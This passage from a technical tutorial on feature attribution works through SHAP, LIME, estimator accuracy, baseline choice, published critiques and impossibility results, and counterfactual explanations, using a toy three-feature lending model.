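- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same value, as income and collateral do.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes v gets 0.
- *Linearity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, so are its attributions.

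Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list, which includes *consistency*: if a model changes so that adding a feature to any subset of the others contributes at least as much as before, that feature's attribution can't fall.

These theorems are about a given v and don't help with choosing one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a background like the toy model's, in which every possible input is equally likely. They stress that a different v produces different scores, and they blame the value function, rather than Shapley's formula, when a feature without influence outranks an influential one.

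### Three answers for one applicant

| Method | Output explained | Starting value | A (income) | B (collateral) | C (default) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | score | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| SHAP | decision | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Linear surrogate | decision | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0.75 |

The SHAP values for the score are in points, and those for the decision are shares of an approval. Both sets start from 0.5 by coincidence. Both give the default a value half the size of income's, while the surrogate assigns the two weights of equal size.

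The model approves exactly those applicants for whom at least two of three things are true: they have an income, they have collateral, they have no default. Over all eight inputs, the three facts therefore count equally towards the decision, and the surrogate's coefficients reflect that, even though the formula weights income at 2 and a default at 1. The SHAP values concern one applicant, for whom two of the three are true.

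A coefficient also measures something different from a contribution. A linear surrogate with coefficients (2, 2, −1) would fit the score perfectly, and its coefficient for C would be −1 even for an applicant without a default. That applicant's SHAP value for C would be +0.5, because having no default is better than average.

Such differences are common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise against calling this a disagreement before checking that the methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, and use the same value function and baseline, and then measuring the approximation error.

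Most of that is easy in the toy case. The surrogate treats an absent feature as 0, and SHAP does the same if the background is the single applicant (0,0,0). SHAP then gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) for the decision, and both methods use the same eight model runs. The remaining difference from (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) comes from the weights in the fit and from SHAP's condition that the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the explained applicant and its output for the background.

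### What stands in for an absent feature

Changing the background changes the SHAP values, even when the model, the applicant and the formula stay the same. Each row below shows SHAP values for the decision on (1,1,1).

| Background | Base | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight applicants | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Only (0,0,0) | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| The four with an open default | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
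| The four whom the model approves | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/4 |
| One "average" applicant, (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |

The default explains nothing when the applicant is compared with others who also have one, but it gets the largest number of the three when the comparison is with approved applicants. Sarpong and Commey regard this dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, because different baselines answer different questions. It becomes a fault when someone doesn't state the baseline or presents one result as the only possible one.

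The last row of the table uses a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee mention, which is to replace absent features with their averages instead of averaging the model's outputs. This makes no difference for a linear output such as the score, but it does for the decision. An imaginary applicant whose income, collateral and default are each set to one half gets a score of 0.5, so the base value is "approve", although the model approves only half of all applicants.

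There are two ways to fill in absent features, and they can give different results when features are correlated. *Marginal* (or interventional) filling-in draws the absent values from the background regardless of the present features. *Conditional* filling-in draws them only from cases that match the present features. The features of the eight equally common applicants are independent, so both methods give the same result.

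Suppose the lender also records whether the applicant owns a home (D), which the formula does not use, and that D always equals collateral (B) among its applicants. For an applicant with all four features at 1, marginal SHAP on the score gives collateral 1 and home ownership 0. Under conditional SHAP, knowing either B or D reveals the other, so whichever joins the subset first gets the whole point, and on average each gets 1/2. Conditional SHAP therefore gives home ownership as much credit as collateral, even though the model does not use home ownership.

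An auditor who wants to know whether the formula uses home ownership needs the marginal version. However, this version runs the model on applicants with collateral but no home. This lender's data contains no such applicants, so a trained model's outputs for them are extrapolation. The conditional version avoids such inputs, but it requires an estimate of how every group of features depends on the others. That estimate often comes from a second model, whose errors then affect the attributions.

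Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations and then approximate them by assuming independence, which yields the marginal version. "SHAP value" can therefore mean the conditional or the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem that the two can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated, and they conclude that a Shapley value is underdetermined unless its value function is specified. For tabular data, they recommend reporting the marginal version by default and also discussing the conditional version where the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

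### Kernel width, sample size and random seed

LIME's kernel width sets how quickly a row's weight falls with distance from the input being explained. The next table shows the surrogate for (1,1,1) refitted to the same eight rows, each still used once but now weighted by closeness. The squared distance D² is the number of features changed from (1,1,1).

| Kernel width σ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
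| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.49 |
| all weights equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

With a very narrow kernel, only single changes count, and of these only the loss of income or collateral reverses the decision, so the coefficients approach (1, 1, 0). With a wide kernel, the coefficients describe the whole model. The method gives no basis for choosing between the two. When there are many features, a narrow kernel may also make the fit depend on a small fraction of the samples. At σ = 1, for example, a sample with ten changed features has a weight of about 0.00005.

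Real inputs have too many altered versions to list, so LIME samples them at random, and a run with a different random seed draws a different sample. Ribeiro and colleagues say the closeness weights make the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

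The toy surrogate supports the more cautious view. If LIME drew N applicants at random from the eight, with equal weights, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 1/(2√N), which is 0.05 for 100 draws and 0.007 for 5,000. More draws make the coefficients more precise, but they don't make the choice of features more stable. If the user asks for the top two features (K = 2), the Lasso has to drop one of the three, and because their true coefficients are the same size, which one it drops depends on chance. Even very small noise breaks the tie, so one run could report income and collateral, and the next income and the default.

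Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable but not more accurate. Rerunning with several seeds shows how much of the explanation is noise, though it can't show whether the kernel width was a sensible choice.

### Exact values and estimates

The SHAP formula requires v for every subset of the features, which means 8 subsets for three features and more than a billion for thirty. Each v is also an average over the background. For a linear model, the shortcut above avoids this computation. For decision trees and tree ensembles, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in polynomial time. It can work through the leaves of each tree instead of the subsets because the path to a leaf involves only some of the features.

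No such shortcut is likely to exist for neural networks in general. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that computing SHAP values exactly is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. SHAP also involves counting. For example, the toy decision's base of 1/2 is the number of approved inputs divided by eight. The proof concerns the worst case, so computing exact values can still be feasible for some networks, and Boetius and colleagues use a network verifier to compute proven bounds on SHAP values.

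Most users rely on estimates. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, uses the fact that SHAP values are also the solution of a weighted linear regression on the subsets. A subset of size s has the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

and the fitted line must match v exactly for the empty set and for the full set. KernelSHAP runs this regression on a random sample of subsets. The procedure is LIME's with another set of weights. LIME favours samples close to the input, which keep nearly all the features, whereas the Shapley weights favour very small and very large subsets alike. With ten features, a subset of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

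*Shapley Values* (2025) notes that if v is linear, the estimate is exact once the sampled subsets differ enough to determine every coefficient. This applies to the lending score, whose v is linear. For the decision, some error generally remains until the sample includes every subset.

One refinement is to sample each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that this cut the error of their estimator by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried. The reason became clear only later. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, show that SHAP values depend only on the differences between subsets and their complements. Rearranging the terms of the toy formula makes this visible:

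$$\phi_A = \tfrac13[v(ABC)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac16[v(AB)-v(C)] + \tfrac16[v(AC)-v(B)] + \tfrac13[v(A)-v(BC)]$$

Adding the same amount to v(A) and v(BC) leaves the Shapley values unchanged. Sampling coalitions in complementary pairs, such as A with BC, keeps this shared amount from adding noise to the estimate.

LeverageSHAP, Musco and Witter's own estimator, changes how often each subset comes up. A row's *leverage score* measures how much it matters to a regression, and for this regression the score depends only on the size of the subset. The algorithm picks a size at random, each equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. With a number of model evaluations of the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ), the estimate φ̃ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

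$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

Here γ measures how badly a linear function fits v. γ is 0 for the toy model's score and 5/16 for its decision.

This guarantee is statistical and fairly weak for an individual feature. It limits the overall error across the list of attributions, so a feature with a small value can still get the wrong sign. The user doesn't know γ in advance, and "of the order of" leaves out a constant factor. The proof covers a version that samples subsets independently, while the released code fixes how many subsets of each size it draws. Musco and Witter believe that the guarantee also holds for the released code but haven't proved it.

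KernelSHAP had no guarantee of this kind for finite samples until 2025. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives sample sizes that are sufficient under certain conditions on v. They are of the order of n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for LeverageSHAP. For 100 features, log⁴ n is about 450 and log² n is about 21. These sample sizes are upper bounds on what each method needs, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs that many more samples than LeverageSHAP.

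Musco and Witter found a smaller gap in their experiments. The table gives the median squared error, relative to the squared size of the true attributions, with ten model evaluations per feature. "Optimised" is the version in the widely used SHAP software library. This version samples in pairs and avoids repeats.

| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
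| California | 0.018 | 0.0021 | 0.00012 |
| Adult | 0.041 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| Communities | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.0092 |

These are squared errors, so 0.088 means the estimate is off by about 30% of the overall size of the attributions, and 0.0092 means it is off by about 10%. Communities was the hardest of the eight datasets for all three methods.

Musco and Witter had to use tree models to know the true values, because TreeSHAP is exact for them. Boetius and colleagues object that tests on trees or very small networks may not show how well estimators work on realistic networks, where people need them most.

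Newer estimators replace the linear regression with a more flexible model. Some fit a tree ensemble to the sampled values of v and report its exact SHAP values. If the ensemble can't represent v, the result stays biased no matter how many samples it gets. RegressionMSR corrects for this by adding an estimate of what the trees missed. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses trees only to find the important combinations of features, then runs a regression on those. With about 100 evaluations per feature, it had the lowest error on all four of their datasets with 60 or more features, but not on any of the four with fewer.

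### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey turn these choices into a ten-item checklist, R1 to R10. They propose it to authors and reviewers and don't claim that it is an agreed standard. The completed checklist for the toy model's SHAP values of (1/3, 1/3, −1/6) could read as follows.

| Item | What to state | Entry for the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, its training and the output explained | 2A + 2B − C − 1, not trained; the yes/no decision for (1,1,1) |
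| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the values appear | Three separate facts; signed, not rescaled |
| R3 | Baseline or background | All eight inputs, equally weighted; base 1/2 |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Marginal; conditional gives the same here |
| R5 | Path, subsets or sampling design | All eight subsets |
| R6 | Axioms that hold and fail | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity hold |
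| R7 | Approximation, samples, seeds, uncertainty | Exact; no random steps |
| R8 | Sanity check | Changing the default's weight from −1 to −4 changes the values to (1/24, 1/24, −11/24) |
| R9 | Faithfulness or stability | Base plus attributions misses v by 0.125 on average over the six partial subsets |
| R10 | Known failure modes that may apply | Real applicants' incomes and collateral are probably correlated |

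R2 matters because grouping features can change the values of features outside the group. If the lender treats income and collateral as one feature, "finances", the decision's SHAP value for finances is 5/8, and the value for the default changes from −1/6 to −1/8. For the check in R8, Sarpong and Commey suggest giving the model random weights or retraining it on shuffled labels. If the attributions hardly change, they can't be evidence about what this particular model learned.

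For LIME, the report should include the kernel width, the limit K, the number of samples and R², since each can affect the explanation or how much to trust it. For KernelSHAP and its successors, it should give the number of evaluations and how much the values vary across several random seeds.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model. The model is a boosted-tree ensemble with 14 columns, which they explain using TreeSHAP and 1,000 background records. Under R10 they note that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Under R7 they enter "exact computation; no sampling error". That is true of the sum over subsets, but if the 1,000 records were sampled from a larger dataset, another sample would give somewhat different values. For a yes/no output with a base near 0.5, the base alone would have a standard error of about 0.016. Anyone reporting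 attributions of that size should repeat the calculation with a second background sample.

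## What can be inferred from an attribution

Even when an attribution is correct, with exact values and a known background, people tend to draw conclusions from it that may be wrong. They conclude that a feature with a large value mattered, that a feature with a value of zero didn't, and that changing the feature would change the output. Auditors may also conclude from a zero that the model ignores a protected attribute such as sex, or from a negative value that it obeys a rule. None of these five conclusions follows in general. The toy lending model is a counterexample to three of them, and a slightly different lender is a counterexample to the other two.

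### A non-zero value for a feature that settled nothing

The applicant (1,1,1) has an income, collateral and an open default. Income and collateral together guarantee approval, so the default makes no difference to this decision, yet its SHAP value is −1/6. The whole −1/6 comes from the terms of the formula that do not fix both income and collateral, so it reflects decisions about applicants who lack one of them.

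Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, turn this into a general objection. They call a feature *relevant* to an output if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation (a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output), and *irrelevant* otherwise. Once the fixed features guarantee the output, fixing another adds nothing to that feature's SHAP value, so the value comes entirely from sets of features that don't guarantee the output. They argue that if SHAP values measured importance for a prediction, they should be zero for irrelevant features and only for those.

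In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that reverses the decision. For (1,1,1), the two such sets are losing the income and losing the collateral. Neither includes the default, so the default is irrelevant.

This kind of mismatch is very common in small models. Among all non-constant functions of four yes/no features, more than 99% have an input for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value. In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for some input. A function counts even if this happens for only one of its 16 inputs, so these figures don't measure how often explanations mislead.

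### A zero for a feature that helped to decide

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's small classifiers has the formula (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), which outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ otherwise. For example, a second lender could use it to judge men (x₁ = 1) by their collateral (x₂) and women (x₁ = 0) by their income (x₃). If all eight combinations are equally common, the SHAP values for two of the applicants are as follows.

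| Applicant | Decision | Sex | Collateral | Income | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with collateral and income | approve | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 | sex and collateral; collateral and income |
| Man with income only | decline | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 | sex and collateral |

The zero in the first row results from two effects that cancel. Learning that the applicant is a man raises the approval rate from 3/4 to 1 if we know only that he has collateral, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if we know only that he has an income. These two changes have equal weight, and the other two terms are zero. His sex is still relevant, because "a man with collateral" is a minimal sufficient reason for the approval.

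The second row has the opposite fault. The applicant's income gets +1/8, although this lender never looks at a man's income.

### From yes/no classifiers to smooth functions

Such examples could be rare accidents, or they could result from treating class labels as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, set out to answer both objections. They prove that for any number of features from four upwards, some yes/no function gives an irrelevant feature the largest SHAP value of all. For models with numerical outputs, they use a function of two features:

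| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1,1), x₁ alone settles the output, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. The average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed and 5/4 with x₂ fixed, so the SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac34\big)+\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac54\big)=0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\big)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14$$

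The feature that decides gets nothing, and the other gets all the credit.

This function takes only three values, so Létoffé and colleagues also construct one over continuous inputs between 0 and 2 that has the same four averages and therefore the same SHAP values. It is *Lipschitz-continuous*, meaning the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. At (1,1), a small increase in x₁ raises the output by twice as much, and a small decrease lowers it by an equal amount. Changing x₂ alone has no effect. The SHAP values are still 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. Another variant smooths out the corners so that the function has any chosen number of derivatives.

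These existence proofs show that neither smoothness nor numerical outputs are enough to prevent the problem, but they don't estimate how often it occurs in trained models.

### Repairing the value function

The critics still want to use Shapley's formula. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output in it with a test of sufficiency: v(S) is 1 if the features in S are a sufficient reason and 0 if they aren't. For the applicant (1,1,1), only the sets that contain both income and collateral pass, so the new values are (1/2, 1/2, 0). For the man with collateral and an income, they are 1/6 for his sex, 2/3 for collateral and 1/6 for income. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature now gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renumbering the classes also leaves the values unchanged.

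The repair loses some information. The new values are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counts against an applicant. They can also be uninformative for a model in which almost every feature matters a little. If only the full set of n features is sufficient, each feature gets 1/n.

The repaired score is also harder to compute. Any score that is zero for irrelevant features and no others can be used to decide whether a feature is relevant. That problem is NP-complete even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva predicted this obstacle before the repair existed.

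A compromise that takes less computation keeps the averages but replaces the model's output with 1 if it equals the output being explained and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tested this on 112 inputs across six small decision trees with numbered classes. The standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified tool did so for none. The change doesn't help if the model's output is already yes or no, so the toy model's −1/6 remains.

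*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the repaired scores for large models. When checking sufficiency over all inputs would take too long, nuSHAP checks only a sample, which can be the training data, and counts a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input contradicts it. This is weaker than sufficiency over the whole input domain, because a single new input can show that the set is not sufficient.

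In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the same critics recommend abandoning existing SHAP implementations wherever rigour is paramount. The critique has also reached database theory, where *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes further scores derived from the Shapley value as possible replacements for SHAP's.

### What SHAP's defenders can say

SHAP's users often defend it by its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one such defence, based on discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. That request goes further than their proofs support. If a SHAP plot suggested a hypothesis and an experiment then confirmed it, the experimental result still holds. Conclusions that rest on the attribution alone have weaker support.

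A better defence is that SHAP values and relevance measure different things. The −1/6 is correct as a statement about averages, because learning about a default makes approval less likely unless we already know that the applicant has both income and collateral. The Shapley axioms require a value of zero only for a feature that never changes v, and the default does change it. Huang and Marques-Silva consider whether the two measures are not comparable, but they insist that an irrelevant feature should count as unimportant. They are right if the question is why this applicant got the loan, but an explanation of how this applicant differs from the average one in ways that affect approval should include the default.

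Relevance has a weakness too, because it ignores how likely the inputs are. Income is relevant to the approval of (1,1,1) because the model would decline (0,1,1). Suppose we compare the applicant with others who have collateral and a default, 999 in 1,000 of whom also have an income. Income's SHAP value is then 0.001, a fair measure of how little it distinguishes this applicant from them. But income is still just as relevant as before, because relevance has no degrees and a single possible exception makes a feature relevant, however rare that exception is.

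The critics' calculations mostly assume that all inputs are equally likely, but this is never true of real applicants. A particular counterexample may therefore disappear with real data. It may also get worse. For example, when measured against the single applicant (0,0,0), the irrelevant default gets an attribution of −1/3 instead of −1/6.

### Would changing the feature change the output?

Applicants usually want to know what they could change. Applicant (0,0,1) has a default and neither income nor collateral, and each of these three facts has a SHAP value of −1/6 for the decision. The model still declines this applicant unless at least two of them improve, although someone could easily read the negative values to mean that any single improvement would help.

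Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. It applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*, which is the efficiency axiom under another name: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the background.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

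SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value and the others stay fixed. The test has two hypotheses, for example "it rises" and "it falls". A rule h takes the attribution and returns the probability of choosing the second hypothesis. The rule's *specificity* is its lowest chance of being right over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and its *sensitivity* is its lowest chance of being right over all models for which the second is true.

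Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for both. A biased coin can raise one at the expense of the other, but they always add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Two assumptions are necessary. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its present value and part of the background lies outside the δ-neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Linear models don't, and for them the inference works, because dividing a feature's SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its background average gives the feature's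 weight.

An example with a single feature z shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input has z = 1, the output there is 1, and the background is the single value z = 0. By completeness, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0). Each of these models follows a straight line from z = 0 to the edge of the neighbourhood.

| Output near z = 1 | f(0) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| rises, as z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
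| falls, as 2 − z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stays at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rises, as z | 1 | 0 |
| rises, as z | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The first two models have the same attribution, 0.5. If a rule outputs "falls" with probability p for that value, it is correct for the first model with probability 1 − p and for the second with probability p. Its specificity and sensitivity therefore can't add up to more than 1. The general proof extends this to any pair of behaviours by changing the model outside the neighbourhood until the attribution reaches the chosen value.

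The same construction shows that an attribution of zero doesn't mean a feature has no effect, since the fourth model's output rises with z and z gets an attribution of 0. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem assumes a continuous feature, so this case doesn't quite fit, because a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the second lender's zero shows that the inference can fail for yes/no features too.

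### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models. Attributions for a particular trained network may still be useful, but they give no guarantee unless the user knows something more about the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues study the average case using the one-feature models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there, and report that the two differ for between a quarter and a half of the models if the background average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. The result also requires a further condition, such as a background whose average x is zero. How often the signs differ can depend heavily on the background. If the background is the single value 0.8 and n = 2, they differ for only about 2% of the models.

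For each of eight tabular and image datasets, they trained ten networks with different random seeds, explained 20 test inputs and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. They asked whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output on average (the recourse task), and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature (their version of finding spurious features). On both tasks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

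The image result is less surprising than it sounds because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel by a tenth of its range rarely changes an image classifier's output much. The results for tables are more relevant to decisions about people.

The theory explains why gradients did well there. For a small enough change, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even then, because their values also depend on the model's behaviour at the background, which may be far from the input.

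### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model many times to answer it. This can succeed where an attribution fails because each run evaluates the model at an input relevant to the question. An attribution combines information from those inputs and others into one number, and the separate parts cannot be recovered from it.

Three runs of the toy model show that no single improvement helps (0,0,1). With continuous features, answering the recourse question means comparing the average output over values slightly above the present one with the average over values slightly below. If the output lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 370 random values on each side are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the model is or how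 many other features it has.

This is a statistical guarantee about an average, for one input and one feature. It can't rule out a narrow interval in which the output suddenly drops, and testing many combinations of features soon takes a lot of computation. Someone also has to specify in advance how far the feature may move and which other features stay fixed. An attribution lets people skip those choices, which is a large part of why it is appealing and why it causes problems.

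### Protected attributes and rules

An auditor who explained only the approval of the man with collateral and an income would see an attribution of zero for sex. Yet the second lender applies different criteria to men and women. It lends to a man with collateral and no income but not to a woman in the same position.

More explanations help in this case. The SHAP value for sex is zero for the four applicants who have both collateral and income, or neither, and +1/4 or −1/4 for the other four. These values average to zero over all eight applicants, so the problem would also not show up in a chart of average signed values. It does show up in the average absolute value, which is 1/8.

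An auditor can infer that a model doesn't use an attribute if the attribute's marginal SHAP value is zero for *every* possible input, the values are exact, and the features are independent in the background data. But if the auditor can go through every input, it is simpler to switch the attribute each time and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the check also produces a specific pair of applicants who differ only in that attribute and get different decisions. Neither check rules out proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. A developer who wants to mislead an auditor can also build a model whose attributions hide what it relies on.

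Attributions are no better as evidence that a model obeys a rule. The first lender's rule is never to approve anyone with an open default. In the toy model, the default has a negative SHAP value for all four applicants who have one (−1/6 for two of them and −1/3 for the other two). Each of their explanations therefore shows the default counting against the applicant, as the rule would suggest, but the model still breaks the rule by approving (1,1,1).

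A larger negative SHAP value wouldn't show that the model obeys the rule either. If the default's weight in the score changes from −1 to −4, the model obeys the rule. The default's SHAP value for (0,0,1) is then −5/24, which is smaller in magnitude than its value of −1/3 for (1,0,1) in the rule-breaking model. A model that declines everyone also obeys the rule, and all its SHAP values are zero. The rule limits the decision for certain inputs, whereas an attribution describes differences between inputs, so no threshold on the attribution can replace checking the decisions.

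### Disagreement between methods

When two attribution methods rank features differently, either at least one ranking is wrong or the methods measure different things. Some disagreement is estimation error. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP tool's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 inputs to decision trees trained on six datasets with yes/no features. They gave the tool uniformly sampled data so that both calculations used the same background. The rankings matched completely for 113 inputs, or 3.5%. For about 70% of the inputs, the tool put at most eight pairs of features in the wrong order, out of 15 to 45 pairs depending on the dataset.

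Tools can also give different results because their definitions differ, and more samples won't remove that disagreement. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, using the same samples for both tools. They measured how much the tools' top five features overlapped, giving most of the weight to the first three. The average overlap ranged from 0 on MNIST to 0.84 on the iris dataset.

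They conclude that the tools are essentially uncorrelated. That is too strong for iris, which has only four features, so two random rankings would average about 0.4 on this measure and identical ones would score 0.94. The MNIST result is much clearer, with a maximum of only 0.06 over 20 test images. But nuSHAP estimates a different quantity from SHAP, so a low overlap doesn't show that SHAP estimates its own quantity badly.

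Agreement between two attribution methods doesn't prove that either is correct. Methods that use the same unsuitable background can produce the same error. For the toy model, the exact SHAP values and the linear surrogate both assign a non-zero value to the irrelevant default.

### Randomised models and planted flaws

Some tests of an attribution method don't require a second method for comparison. If an attribution describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using saliency maps, which are attributions with one value per pixel. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained the model on shuffled labels, so that it could only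 memorise its training images.

When the network's upper layers were randomized, maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the network's last image features, changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. People had found such maps convincing because the outlines followed the object in the picture.

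Passing this test doesn't establish much. The toy model's SHAP values pass a similar check because they change with the default's weight, but a feature that had no bearing on the decision still has a value of −1/6.

Planting a flaw in a model is a more demanding test of explanation methods, because the evaluator knows what the explanation should reveal. In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on artificial signals, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations exposed them. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know in advance what to look for, especially when the signal was a blur, which has no particular location. Some also pointed to a spurious signal in models that didn't rely on it.

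Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier was an easier case, because the suspicious features were whole words that anyone could recognise as out of place.

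## What a counterfactual explanation promises

The applicant (0,0,1) couldn't learn from attributions what to change. A *counterfactual explanation* addresses that question by giving a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once on that input. But an applicant who acts on the explanation also needs the change to be possible, and needs whatever model the lender is using months later to approve the changed application.

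### The search for a nearby input

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had been different and all others the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. For an input x, a model f and a target output y′, they look for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

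The first term measures how far the model's output is from the target, and the second measures how far x′ is from the original input. In practice, the method solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. Later papers mostly search for the closest x′ that the model puts in the desired class.

Whoever generates a counterfactual has several decisions to make.

1. Choose the target output, which can be a class or a score.
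2. Decide which features may change. An applicant can't change their age or race, for instance.
3. Choose the distance d.
4. Set limits on what counts as a plausible input, such as permitted ranges or a resemblance to real cases.
5. Search. Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, and start it from several random points because a single run can get stuck.
6. Run the model on the result and check that it gives the target output.

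The last step can make a large difference. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested ROAR-LIME, which searches for counterfactuals on a LIME-style surrogate of a neural network. On a wine-quality dataset, the network itself gave the desired class to only 73% of the inputs it suggested.

The toy applicant (1,0,1) has an income and an open default but no collateral. The score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the model declines. Adding collateral raises the score to 2 and clearing the default raises it to 1, and either change is enough for approval. If the target is an approval (1) and the distance is the number of changed features, the formula gives a total of 1 for each change and λ for changing nothing. The two changes therefore tie for the lowest total when λ is above 1. If the target is instead a score of exactly 1, clearing the default has the lower total, because the squared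 term penalises the score of 2 for overshooting the target.

### A true statement, good advice and a counterexample

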